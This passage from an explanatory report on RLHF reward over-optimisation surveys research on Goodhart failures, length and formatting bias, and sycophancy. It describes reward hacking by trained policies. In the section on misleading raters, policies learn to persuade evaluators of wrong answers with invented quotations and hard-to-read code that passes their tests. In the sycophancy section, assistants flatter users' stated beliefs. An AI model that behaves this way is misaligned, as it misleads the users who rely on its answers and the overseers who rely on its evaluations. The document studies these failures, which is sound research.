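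### Summaries that copied, and summaries that got worse

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to teach it to continue a story in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. They then collected 60,000 comparisons for summarising Reddit posts and another 60,000 for summarising news articles. Raters preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96 per cent of the time for Reddit and 84 per cent for news.

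The policy had mostly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 per cent on news, though it usually skipped greetings and other preamble. Raters slightly preferred the cruder method of copying the first three sentences.

Ziegler and colleagues suggest that raters preferred copied summaries partly because copying is an easy way to be accurate, and raters were instructed to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind for each task and found 26 and 29 of the copied ones accurate, against 8 and 19 from a model trained to imitate human summaries. The raters were therefore rewarding something valuable, but accuracy doesn't explain why copied sentences beat the human summaries so heavily. The researchers also suspected that some raters mainly checked for copying, because that is quick to do.

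Later results from Stiennon and colleagues help distinguish between the two explanations. On news articles, their closely supervised raters also preferred the first three sentences to the human summary, and the researchers generally agreed when they checked. A preference for copied news is therefore weak evidence of careless rating. On Reddit posts, Ziegler's raters had preferred the first three sentences to the human summary 97 per cent of the time, but simple copying did poorly with Stiennon's raters. This makes the suspicion about quick checking much more plausible for Reddit posts.

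In response, Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons in large batches, trained the raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored agreement throughout. Raters then agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another. Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained on these comparisons to the human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. For an imitation-trained model about ten times its size, the figure was 43 per cent.

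Better raters did not prevent over-optimisation. Using an earlier version of their reward model, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker KL penalties and asked raters to compare the results with human summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With further training, the reward model predicted that raters would like the summaries more, but they liked them less, and eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with their choices. Over-optimisation differs from ordinary over-fitting, in which a model does well only on its training examples, because an over-optimised policy also gets high reward-model scores on new prompts.

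### The laws of over-optimisation

Measuring how fast the decline sets in takes a huge number of judgments, since someone has to evaluate the policy at many stages of training and for many reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a large reward model. This "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the answer it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons and then optimised policies against the proxies. Because the gold model could easily score any answer, they could track the "true" reward at every stage.

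They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. The other, *best-of-n*, leaves the policy's parameters alone: it draws *n* answers, scores them all with the proxy and returns the highest. A standard formula gives its KL divergence from the original policy as log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Gao and colleagues wrote *d* for the square root of the KL divergence and set the average gold reward of the starting policy to zero. Two simple curves then fitted the gold reward *R*:

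- for best-of-n, *R* = *d*(α − β*d*);
- for reinforcement learning, *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*).

In both, α describes the initial gain from optimising and β how strongly that gain erodes. Their values depend on the reward model and the method. This example uses α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, chosen only for illustration.

| Answers drawn, *n* | *d* | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
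| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gold reward peaks at *d* = α/2β = 2, which corresponds to picking from about 147 answers. Picking from 60,000 gives hardly more gold reward than picking from four. The average proxy score keeps rising down the table, because the best of 60,000 draws can't score lower than the best of the first thousand among them. At *d* = 4, or roughly 24 million draws, the gold reward would be back to zero. If a better reward model halved β to 0.125, the gold reward would instead peak at *d* = 4, with a value of 2.

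Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. This is good evidence that the curve does more than summarize the data it was based on. The reinforcement learning curve is less reliable near the start, where its slope is infinite, which is impossible for a real policy.

Larger reward models made β smaller, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, though less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance whatever their size. Training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but making four passes over the same comparisons worked no better than making one. Policy size mattered surprisingly little. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost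 the same KL divergence.

Reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL divergence from the initial policy than best-of-n did for the same gain in proxy score. KL divergence is therefore a poor measure for comparing how much optimization different methods have applied. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy score, although gold reward rose somewhat higher under reinforcement learning before declining.

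Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of data limits the gain over the starting policy. They treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution. They prove that, with *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, the gain can grow no faster than the square root of the smaller of log *M* and *K*. This is partly because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers and carry no information about the rest, and the largest of many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. Developers who allow *K* to go far beyond log *M* gain nothing more from the data and risk over-optimising.

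They tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward closely followed the square root of log *M*, which accounted for 99 per cent of the variation for the smallest proxy. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and slightly better when the comparisons contained random errors. The exact form is therefore uncertain, but the gain clearly grows slowly. If it were exactly proportional to the square root of log *M*, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40 per cent.

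A gold model is still a reward model, and Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. Their curves show how far a proxy departs from the source of its training comparisons. If that source favours outputs people don't want, as some of Ziegler's raters seem to have done, a policy can reach the peak gold score and still copy sentences. The proxies and the gold model also came from the same family of language models, so they may share errors that a person would have caught. Stiennon and colleagues also saw a decline with human raters, so at least the general shape of the curves isn't an artefact of using a gold model in place of people.

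### Four ways for a score to fail

Over-optimisation has more than one cause. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms.

*Regressional* failure comes from noise, because selecting for a high score selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors. *Embedded Agency (2019)* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, where the tallest candidate will probably be good, but not as good as the height suggests. If quality and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, an answer that scores three points above average is on average only 1.5 points above average in quality. Quality still rises with the score, so noise of this kind can make high-scoring answers worse than their scores suggest, but it can't make the gold reward fall.

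A reward model's scores can mislead at the high end when its errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors, though rare, are much more common than in a normal distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the quality itself, higher scores go with lower quality among the highest-scoring cases.

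*Extremal* failure happens when optimisation leaves the range in which the score was reliable. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. The third answer in the earlier example is similar, because the score looked excellent only while that answer was rare. Gao and colleagues think extremal failure is the main reason their gold rewards fell, and they link it to β. They attribute the gap in the initial slope, before any decline, to regressional failure.

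In *causal* failure, score and quality are correlated only because something else causes both. A reward model may learn to reward length for this reason, as the essay graders did. This would look much like regressional failure in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so their curves can't distinguish the two.

*Adversarial* failure requires someone with goals of their own. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Teachers who prepare pupils for one published test respond to a similar incentive. Gao and colleagues considered the models of 2022 too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warned that their scaling laws might not hold for models that could.

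### Early stopping, KL penalties and ensembles

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the gold reward starts to fall, but finding that point takes a separate measurement. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes a method from 2022 that splits the comparisons in half and trains a reward model on each half. One reward model is used to train the language model and the other to check the results. In the 2022 work, the two models' scores began to separate after about 150,000 training samples. But this check may come too late, because, as *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) notes, both reward models started from language models pretrained on the same data and are therefore likely to share errors.

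Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did little more than stop the training early. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score without changing the gold reward, which widened the gap between them. They cautioned that the result might depend on their training settings.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors have heavy tails. A policy can then move a tiny share of its probability onto rare answers with enormous mistaken scores. This can make its average reward arbitrarily high while its KL divergence stays small and its answers are on average no better than before. If the errors have light tails, weakening the penalty can improve the answers. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, so the result is more relevant to future sources of reward than to the declines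 already seen.

Other researchers tried to improve the score itself by combining several reward models into an *ensemble*. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons, each with different random starting values for its new output layer and a different data order. They used either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus an amount that grew with the spread of the scores. An answer that one model wrongly scores high therefore gets a low combined score if the other four score it low. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a gold model, but they reversed a quarter of the comparisons at random to imitate disagreement among real raters.

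With best-of-n, both methods removed over-optimisation up to the 12,500 answers tested, and the final gold reward was up to about 75 per cent higher than with a single reward model. Plain averaging still led to over-optimisation on the noisy comparisons. With reinforcement learning, the ensembles reduced the decline in gold reward but needed a small KL penalty (λ = 0.01) to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which reduced performance considerably.

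These results come from small models and an artificial judge. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and got a more mixed result. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the initial parameters and the order of the data, and made five reward models from each. All 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, their top choices differed more than half the time. They also disagreed more as a policy was trained against one of them. Evidently, how a reward model scores unfamiliar answers depends on chance, because the comparisons don't determine it.

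Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs did better than ensembles from a single run, and both did better than a single reward model. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking, because all the members shared some errors. Policies trained for factual accuracy still wrote summaries that were too short, and policies trained for helpfulness still overused stock formats. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that as an ensemble grows, independent errors cancel out but any bias the members share remains. If every member learned from raters who overvalue the same trait, a larger ensemble overvalues that trait more consistently.

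Fresh comparisons address the problem more directly, because raters then see the kinds of answer that the policy has drifted towards. Gao and colleagues used their law to estimate the benefit. If developers divide a run of total distance *d* into *k* equal stages and train a new reward model before each, the final gold reward increases by β*d* log *k*. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage and that the distances add up, but they tested neither assumption. By this estimate, retraining also does not reduce the loss from noise.

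Over-optimisation also occurs in some newer methods, which adjust the policy directly on the comparisons without training a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in these methods, using GPT-4 as the judge. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning described the results well, although a quadratic in *d* did about equally well.

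### Testing a reward model before training on it

To check a reward model before spending money on training against it, developers usually use a benchmark of answer pairs, in which the model should give the better answer the higher score. The 25 reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues already cast doubt on this test, because models with nearly equal accuracy made very different choices.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 published reward models with two policies on mathematics problems. For each reward model, they drew up to 1,024 answers per problem, selected answers by score, and plotted the score and accuracy of those selected. They measured over-optimisation as the area between the two curves divided by the area under the accuracy curve. This measure was a good predictor of how well policies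 performed after training or best-of-n selection.

Benchmark accuracy was a poor predictor of over-optimisation. The mathematics part of RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, pairs a correct solution written by a person with an incorrect one written by a version of GPT-4. Scores on those pairs accounted for at most about 3 per cent of the variation in over-optimisation. One reason is that the human solutions were far shorter, averaging 219 tokens compared with 407 for the machine-written ones, so a reward model could identify the correct solution from its length alone. Niven and Kao found the same weakness in the argument benchmark, where a model could use the word "not" to pick the correct answer.

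Kim and colleagues got much better predictions when they compared three correct and three incorrect answers to each problem, drawn from a variety of models. This design accounted for 84 to 94 per cent of the variation. But the designs that best predicted over-optimisation were not the best at predicting how policies would perform after reinforcement learning. One design reached nearly 90 per cent for over-optimisation but only 74 per cent for policy performance, where another exceeded 83 per cent. The researchers therefore advise against choosing a benchmark solely by how well it predicts over-optimisation.

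They chose mathematics because a correct answer determines which response is better. Advice, explanations and essays have no such check, so benchmarks for them rely on the same kind of human or machine judgment that the reward model imitates. A reward model at the top of a general benchmark may still misjudge unusual text. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found that leading reward models can score meaningless text above good answers.

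## What human raters reward besides correctness, 2021 to 2026

When a reward model scores gibberish highly, the error is its own, since no rater would choose gibberish. Other misplaced rewards come from the raters, and even a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would reproduce them. Raters often have little time or knowledge to check an answer. In one of the experiments below, they earned 60 pence for searching a pair of answers for seven kinds of error. Raters therefore rely on cues that usually go with quality, such as length, a tidy layout or a confident tone.

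Relying on a cue is sensible until someone trains a policy on the resulting judgments. Suppose that 50 of 100 answers sound confident and 40 of those are correct, while only 25 of the 50 hesitant ones are. A hurried rater who approves only the confident answers approves 50, of which 10 are wrong. Training then makes all the answers sound confident without changing what they claim. The rater now approves all 100, including 35 wrong ones. Approval has doubled, but correctness is still 65 per cent, and confidence no longer helps the rater tell correct answers from wrong ones. This is a causal failure, because the writer's knowledge was a common cause of confidence and correctness, and training changed only the confidence.

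### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, used RLHF to train 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to general questions, Stack ranks technical answers by upvotes, and RLCD compares helpful and deliberately unhelpful replies written by a language model. Training made answers longer on all three, and on WebGPT the average length rose from 100 tokens to 230.

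To estimate how much of the rise in reward came from length, the researchers grouped answers into 20-token bands and compared rewards within each band before and after training. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bands, so about 98 per cent of the gain came from longer answers. Length accounted for about 73 per cent of the gain on RLCD and 47 per cent on Stack, where answers were already close to the length limit.

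Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with the formula 1 − |length/*L* − 1|, where *L* is a target length. With a target of 120 tokens, an answer of 120 tokens gets 1, and an answer of 60 or 180 gets 0.5. The table gives each method's win rate against the fine-tuned model that training started from, so 50 per cent is a tie.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with a learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
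| Length reward, with KL penalty | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Length reward, no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight answers from the fine-tuned model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

A reward for length alone reproduced nearly all of the measured benefit of RLHF. The judges were simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models, and they may favour length themselves. That can't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers gave longer text than training on the length reward but won less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages padding by repetition, so the policy has to lengthen its answers with more description. Some of the longer answers may therefore have been better. Either way, a good win rate doesn't prove that a reward model has learned much beyond length.

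The WebGPT reward model probably learned little besides a preference for longer answers. It agreed with human choices on new pairs 61.5 per cent of the time. When researchers balanced the training comparisons so that longer answers had no advantage, agreement fell to 52.6 per cent, little better than guessing. Adding good answers to other prompts as examples of bad answers worked better. This halved the correlation between reward and length, from 0.72 to 0.35, and agreement rose slightly.

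### Lists and bold type

Later votes show the same preference for length. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) analysed almost 50,000 votes, covering more than 70 models, from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people choose between answers from two models. Preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. Lists appeared in 39 per cent of preferred answers and 32 per cent of rejected ones, and bold type in 7.6 and 4.5 per cent respectively. These gaps don't prove that the formatting won votes, because stronger models may write better answers and also use more lists.

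To test reward models more cleanly, the researchers removed only the formatting from answers that contained a list or bold type, then checked how often the reward model scored the formatted version higher. An unbiased model would do so half the time. A reward model trained on comparisons without any lists scored the version with a list higher 51 per cent of the time. When the researchers added pairs in which the version with a list always won, and these made up 0.7 per cent of the data, the figure rose to 77.5 per cent. The same proportion of pairs favouring bold type raised the figure for bold type from 57.5 to 88 per cent.

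A few hundred pairs were therefore enough to bias the model. The experiment may somewhat exaggerate the danger, because the researchers had removed every other example of the format, including any in which the plain answer won. Ordinary comparison data would contain some of these counterexamples.

Policies trained on the biased reward models used more bold type and more lists. The effect was stronger when the policy kept producing new answers for the reward model to score than when it learned from one fixed batch. Zhang and colleagues explain that a policy can change its formatting far more easily than improve its content. If adding a list and correcting a subtle error bring the same reward, the policy will learn to add lists much sooner.

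### Confident tone

Raters can see an answer's length and formatting, but a confident tone can make them less likely to notice that the answer is false. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave five models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively and persuasively. Crowdworkers marked the errors they found, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. Excluding refusals, the shares of answers with a factual error were as follows.

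| Instruction to the model | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found errors in about twice as many authoritative answers as cautious ones, while the crowdworkers reported errors in fewer than a third as many. Cautious answers had fewer errors partly because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, so either many didn't or they checked mainly what already sounded doubtful. The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain because the researchers checked only 300 answers across five styles, or roughly 60 per style, and were not independent judges of their own hypothesis.

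Another of their tests suggests why crowdworkers missed the errors. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer that a model had written for a different prompt, which made the answer irrelevant but no less factual. The crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but also marked it as less factual. They seem to have formed an impression of the whole answer and then judged the details to match. When a separate group gave overall marks from 1 to 5, a refusal to answer lowered the mark far more than a factual error did.

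It is harder to tell from this study whether RLHF itself makes models more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. But the models differ in many other ways, including size and training data, and Hosking and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. In the later Chatbot Arena votes, an affirmative tone was only slightly more common in preferred answers, at 7.3 per cent against 6.5. That comparison doesn't show whether the tone hid any mistakes. The next section discusses how agreeing with users' opinions can please raters in a similar way.

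### Style copied from a stronger model

In 2023 several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested this by training Meta's LLaMA models on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. About 70 crowdworkers compared these imitation models with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which answer. They rated about 70 per cent of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

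The copies became worse on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before the training and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. But the copies had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also did so 13 per cent of the time, the most heavily trained copy 81 per cent, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83 per cent. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 per cent, the same as ChatGPT's.

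In one example, a user asks how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another. ChatGPT and the copy both open with an overview, list the differences and close with a summary, but ChatGPT's answer is mostly right and the copy's is completely wrong. A reader who doesn't know the algorithms can judge the answers by little besides their layout.

Nobody used the crowdworkers' ratings for training in this experiment, so it is evidence about raters more than about RLHF. It also does not rule out transferring knowledge by copying, since the same model's score rose from 20 to 27 when Gudibande and colleagues trained it on about 6,000 short factual questions and answers generated by ChatGPT. The model picked up a general manner from broad conversations but learned facts only from data that concentrated on them. Using a larger base model also helped much more than adding conversations.

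### Persuading raters of wrong answers

The experiments so far show that raters respond to cues and that reward models pick up some of the same preferences. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to real people by comparing raters' verdicts with known correct answers.

The experiments used two tasks. In the first, from a reading test called QuALITY, the model gets a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, then chooses one and argues for it. In the second, from a benchmark called APPS, it writes a program to solve a puzzle, and the program counts as correct if it passes all the benchmark's tests for that puzzle. The starting models each had about 7 billion parameters and had already learned to imitate good solutions.

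For the reading task, the researchers trained two policies, each with a different reward model. The task-specific reward model was trained on human verdicts on similar arguments, and the general one on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model. Raters in a pilot study mostly judged programs by running two or three simple tests, so the researchers set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

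The raters were better qualified than most. The researchers hired 45 people for the reading task and kept 35 after a trial round, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students. Ten students experienced in Python judged the programs. Raters had three minutes to judge an argument, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own test cases. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from before or after RLHF. Each task used 250 questions.

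| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers that raters approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed, falling by 1.8 points with the general reward, according to figures restated in *The Policy Cliff* (2025). The raters' error rate of 58.5 per cent on a question with two answers was higher than the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. If correctness stayed level in that case, the changes in approval and error imply that raters wrongly approved about 11 more answers in every 100 and wrongly rejected about 5 more.

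Wen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. A few gullible raters didn't cause the change, because error rates rose for 71 to 90 per cent of raters, depending on the setting. Carelessness is also unlikely, because raters used their full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540).

Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After RLHF, they were consistent and supported by invented quotations or statistics that sounded plausible. Incorrect programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied on running tests. In one case, a wrong program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests. The pre-RLHF model's program passed 58.3 per cent, but the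 rater found the mistake because the program was clearly structured.

As a control, the researchers repeated the training with the true reward, which was 1 only for a correct answer or for a program that passed every test. On a sample of 160 questions, correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Wrong answers misled people far less often than after training on the stand-in rewards. This suggests that the stand-in rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made wrong answers more misleading. The comparison is less clean for reading than for programming, because the true reward in the reading task did not depend on the argument. The arguments therefore stayed unconvincing, and raters often said they were unsure.

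### Did the setup force the result?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found from the code that the reading task had been nearly impossible to learn. The code cut each passage to about 480 tokens before giving it to the policy, and gave the reward models none of it. When they asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, it judged 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened ones insufficient to settle the question. The policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward models couldn't identify it, so a more convincing argument was almost the only way to score higher. In their own reproduction, the trained policies gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

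Chandna and colleagues then repaired the reading task with the general reward. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas the original policy had stayed at around 50. When they shortened the passages again but kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. The full passage clearly accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. The new model or the new prompts prevented the original decline, but the researchers couldn't afford the runs needed to determine which.

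In a reply printed with the forum version of the critique, Wen and colleagues said they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate raters who have no time to check a long text. They added that shortening inputs is common outside the largest companies and that they never rewarded deception directly. Imitating hurried raters is a fair reason to withhold the passage from the reward model, but it doesn't explain why the policy saw only about a tenth of a typical passage. The original paper claimed to study a standard form of RLHF and did not mention that the policy's input was cut.

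The critics' evidence also has gaps. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming policy, and nobody else appears to have repeated the study on newer models. The programming policy's training setup truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But most descriptions were complete, so the criticism weakens the programming result less than the reading result.

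Wen's human data still show that careful people become worse judges when a policy has learned to persuade rather than to be right. It is much less certain how often ordinary RLHF produces such a policy. The repaired run suggests that a policy will learn correct answers when it can produce them and the reward can distinguish them from incorrect ones. If so, the risk is greatest on questions that are too hard for both the policy and whoever scores it. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

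### Taking length out of the reward

If a reward model mixes quality with a known cue, developers can try to separate the two. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) changes the reward model's last layer to output two numbers, one for quality and one for length. Training fits their sum to people's choices between answers, using the usual Bradley-Terry formula. Extra loss terms push the length number to correlate with the token count and the quality number not to. Developers then discard the length number and train the policy on the quality number alone.

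Suppose that raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 73 per cent of the time. An ordinary reward model has to score the longer answer one point higher. ODIN can assign that point to its length score and leave the quality scores equal, so writing more doesn't raise the policy's reward.

To test ODIN fairly, Chen and colleagues trained many policies with different settings and compared the best score each method reached at each answer length. ODIN outperformed ordinary reward models, even when those were combined with carefully tuned length penalties and reward limits. The scores came mainly from language model judges, which have their own biases, but comparing answers of equal length removes the most obvious one.

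Zhang and colleagues later extended the idea to formatting. Bold type is so rare that many training batches contain none, leaving no correlation to measure, so they grouped the comparisons that contained it and skipped the extra terms for the rest. Their ordinary reward model had scored responses with bold type higher 89 per cent of the time and responses with lists higher 92.5 per cent of the time. With the corrected model, these figures fell to 50.5 and 53 per cent, and accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark barely fell. Deleting every comparison that contained either format also removed the bias, but it discarded 57 per cent of the data and lowered accuracy by several points.

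The method has two limits. Good answers to difficult questions may need to be longer, and a quality score required not to correlate with length can undervalue them. A developer also has to name the cue and count it, which is easy for tokens and asterisks, but there is no such count for invented statistics or subtle fallacies like those that misled Wen's raters.

### Is RLHF "just style"?

Findings like these gave RLHF a reputation for changing only a model's style. Nathan Lambert disputes this in the RLHF textbook mentioned earlier, arguing that style is closely tied to the information an answer conveys and that good presentation is a large part of what makes a model useful. For example, an explanation is better when its order and length suit the reader.

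Some of the evidence often cited against RLHF comes from models trained without it, such as Gudibande's, which learned by imitation. In Wen's control and the repaired reading task, reinforcement learning made answers more accurate, which a change of style could not do. Even in Singhal's experiments, about half of the gain on technical questions was unrelated to length. Command 52B earned the same ratings as Llama 2 with a more modest tone, so quality doesn't have to come with assertiveness.

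Lambert's argument is less useful to someone who wants to use ratings to measure understanding. On the WebGPT comparisons, 98 per cent of the improvement in reward came from length, and the score alone did not show this. A pupil may well learn more from a long, orderly account of the freezing lake than from the physicist's terse one, in which case a rater is right to prefer the long version. But that preference is not evidence that the model which wrote it could predict what would happen in a salt lake.

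## User votes and thumbs-up ratings as training signals, 2023 to 2026

Unlike paid raters, users judge answers to their own questions, so they know what they needed and may find out later whether the answer worked. They also rate for free and in enormous numbers. From 2023 on, developers relied increasingly on users' votes and ratings, first to compare models and then to train them. But users often already have an opinion when they ask, and an answer that agrees with it is pleasant to read whether or not it is right.

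### Sycophancy and what preference data reward

*Sycophancy* in a language model means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained with human feedback. In one test they asked for comments on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution, sometimes adding "I really like the argument" or "I really dislike the argument". The assistants praised the same text more when the user claimed to like it and less when the user claimed to dislike it. In another test they challenged correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of the questions.

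When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27 per cent, even though the user added "I'm really not sure". Llama 2 had the largest drop. The last test used famous poems that the user attributed to the wrong poet. An assistant that could identify John Donne as the author of "Song" would still discuss it as Sylvia Plath's if the user did.

To test whether human feedback encourages sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression estimated how much each feature affected a reply's chance of being chosen. It correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of new choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.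 Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors, and truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen, though no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points.

The researchers then wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. They compared a persuasive reply that agreed with the user against a bare correction and a correction with an explanation. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive reply higher than the bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored the explained correction higher than the persuasive reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it still favoured the false reply 45 per cent of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold these beliefs, so the false replies had persuaded them,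 as in Wen's experiments, rather than flattered them. A user who does hold the belief has a further reason to prefer agreement.

Optimising for the reward model by picking the best of up to 32 answers reduced two forms of sycophancy, but two forms increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so human preferences can't be its only source. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) instead proposes that models give too much weight to any claim in the prompt. When a user and an outside source backed different wrong answers, models followed the outside source more often. A reward for pleasing the user doesn't explain that result, although it could still make an existing tendency worse.

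Agreeing with the user is also often correct. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred reply was the more agreeable one, minus the percentage in which it was the less agreeable one. In all three datasets, the two replies often agreed with the user equally.

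| Type of claim | HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | Chatbot Arena (public votes) | Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and part of it is a preference for confirming things that are true. The last row is more worrying for anyone who wants to train on public votes. When Chatbot Arena users made a moral claim that the grader judged invalid, they preferred agreement more strongly than when they stated a valid fact. The crowdworkers hardly showed this, perhaps because they were only playing the user. The three groups also saw different questions, so this isn't a clean comparison of paid raters with the public.

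### Chatbot Arena and style control

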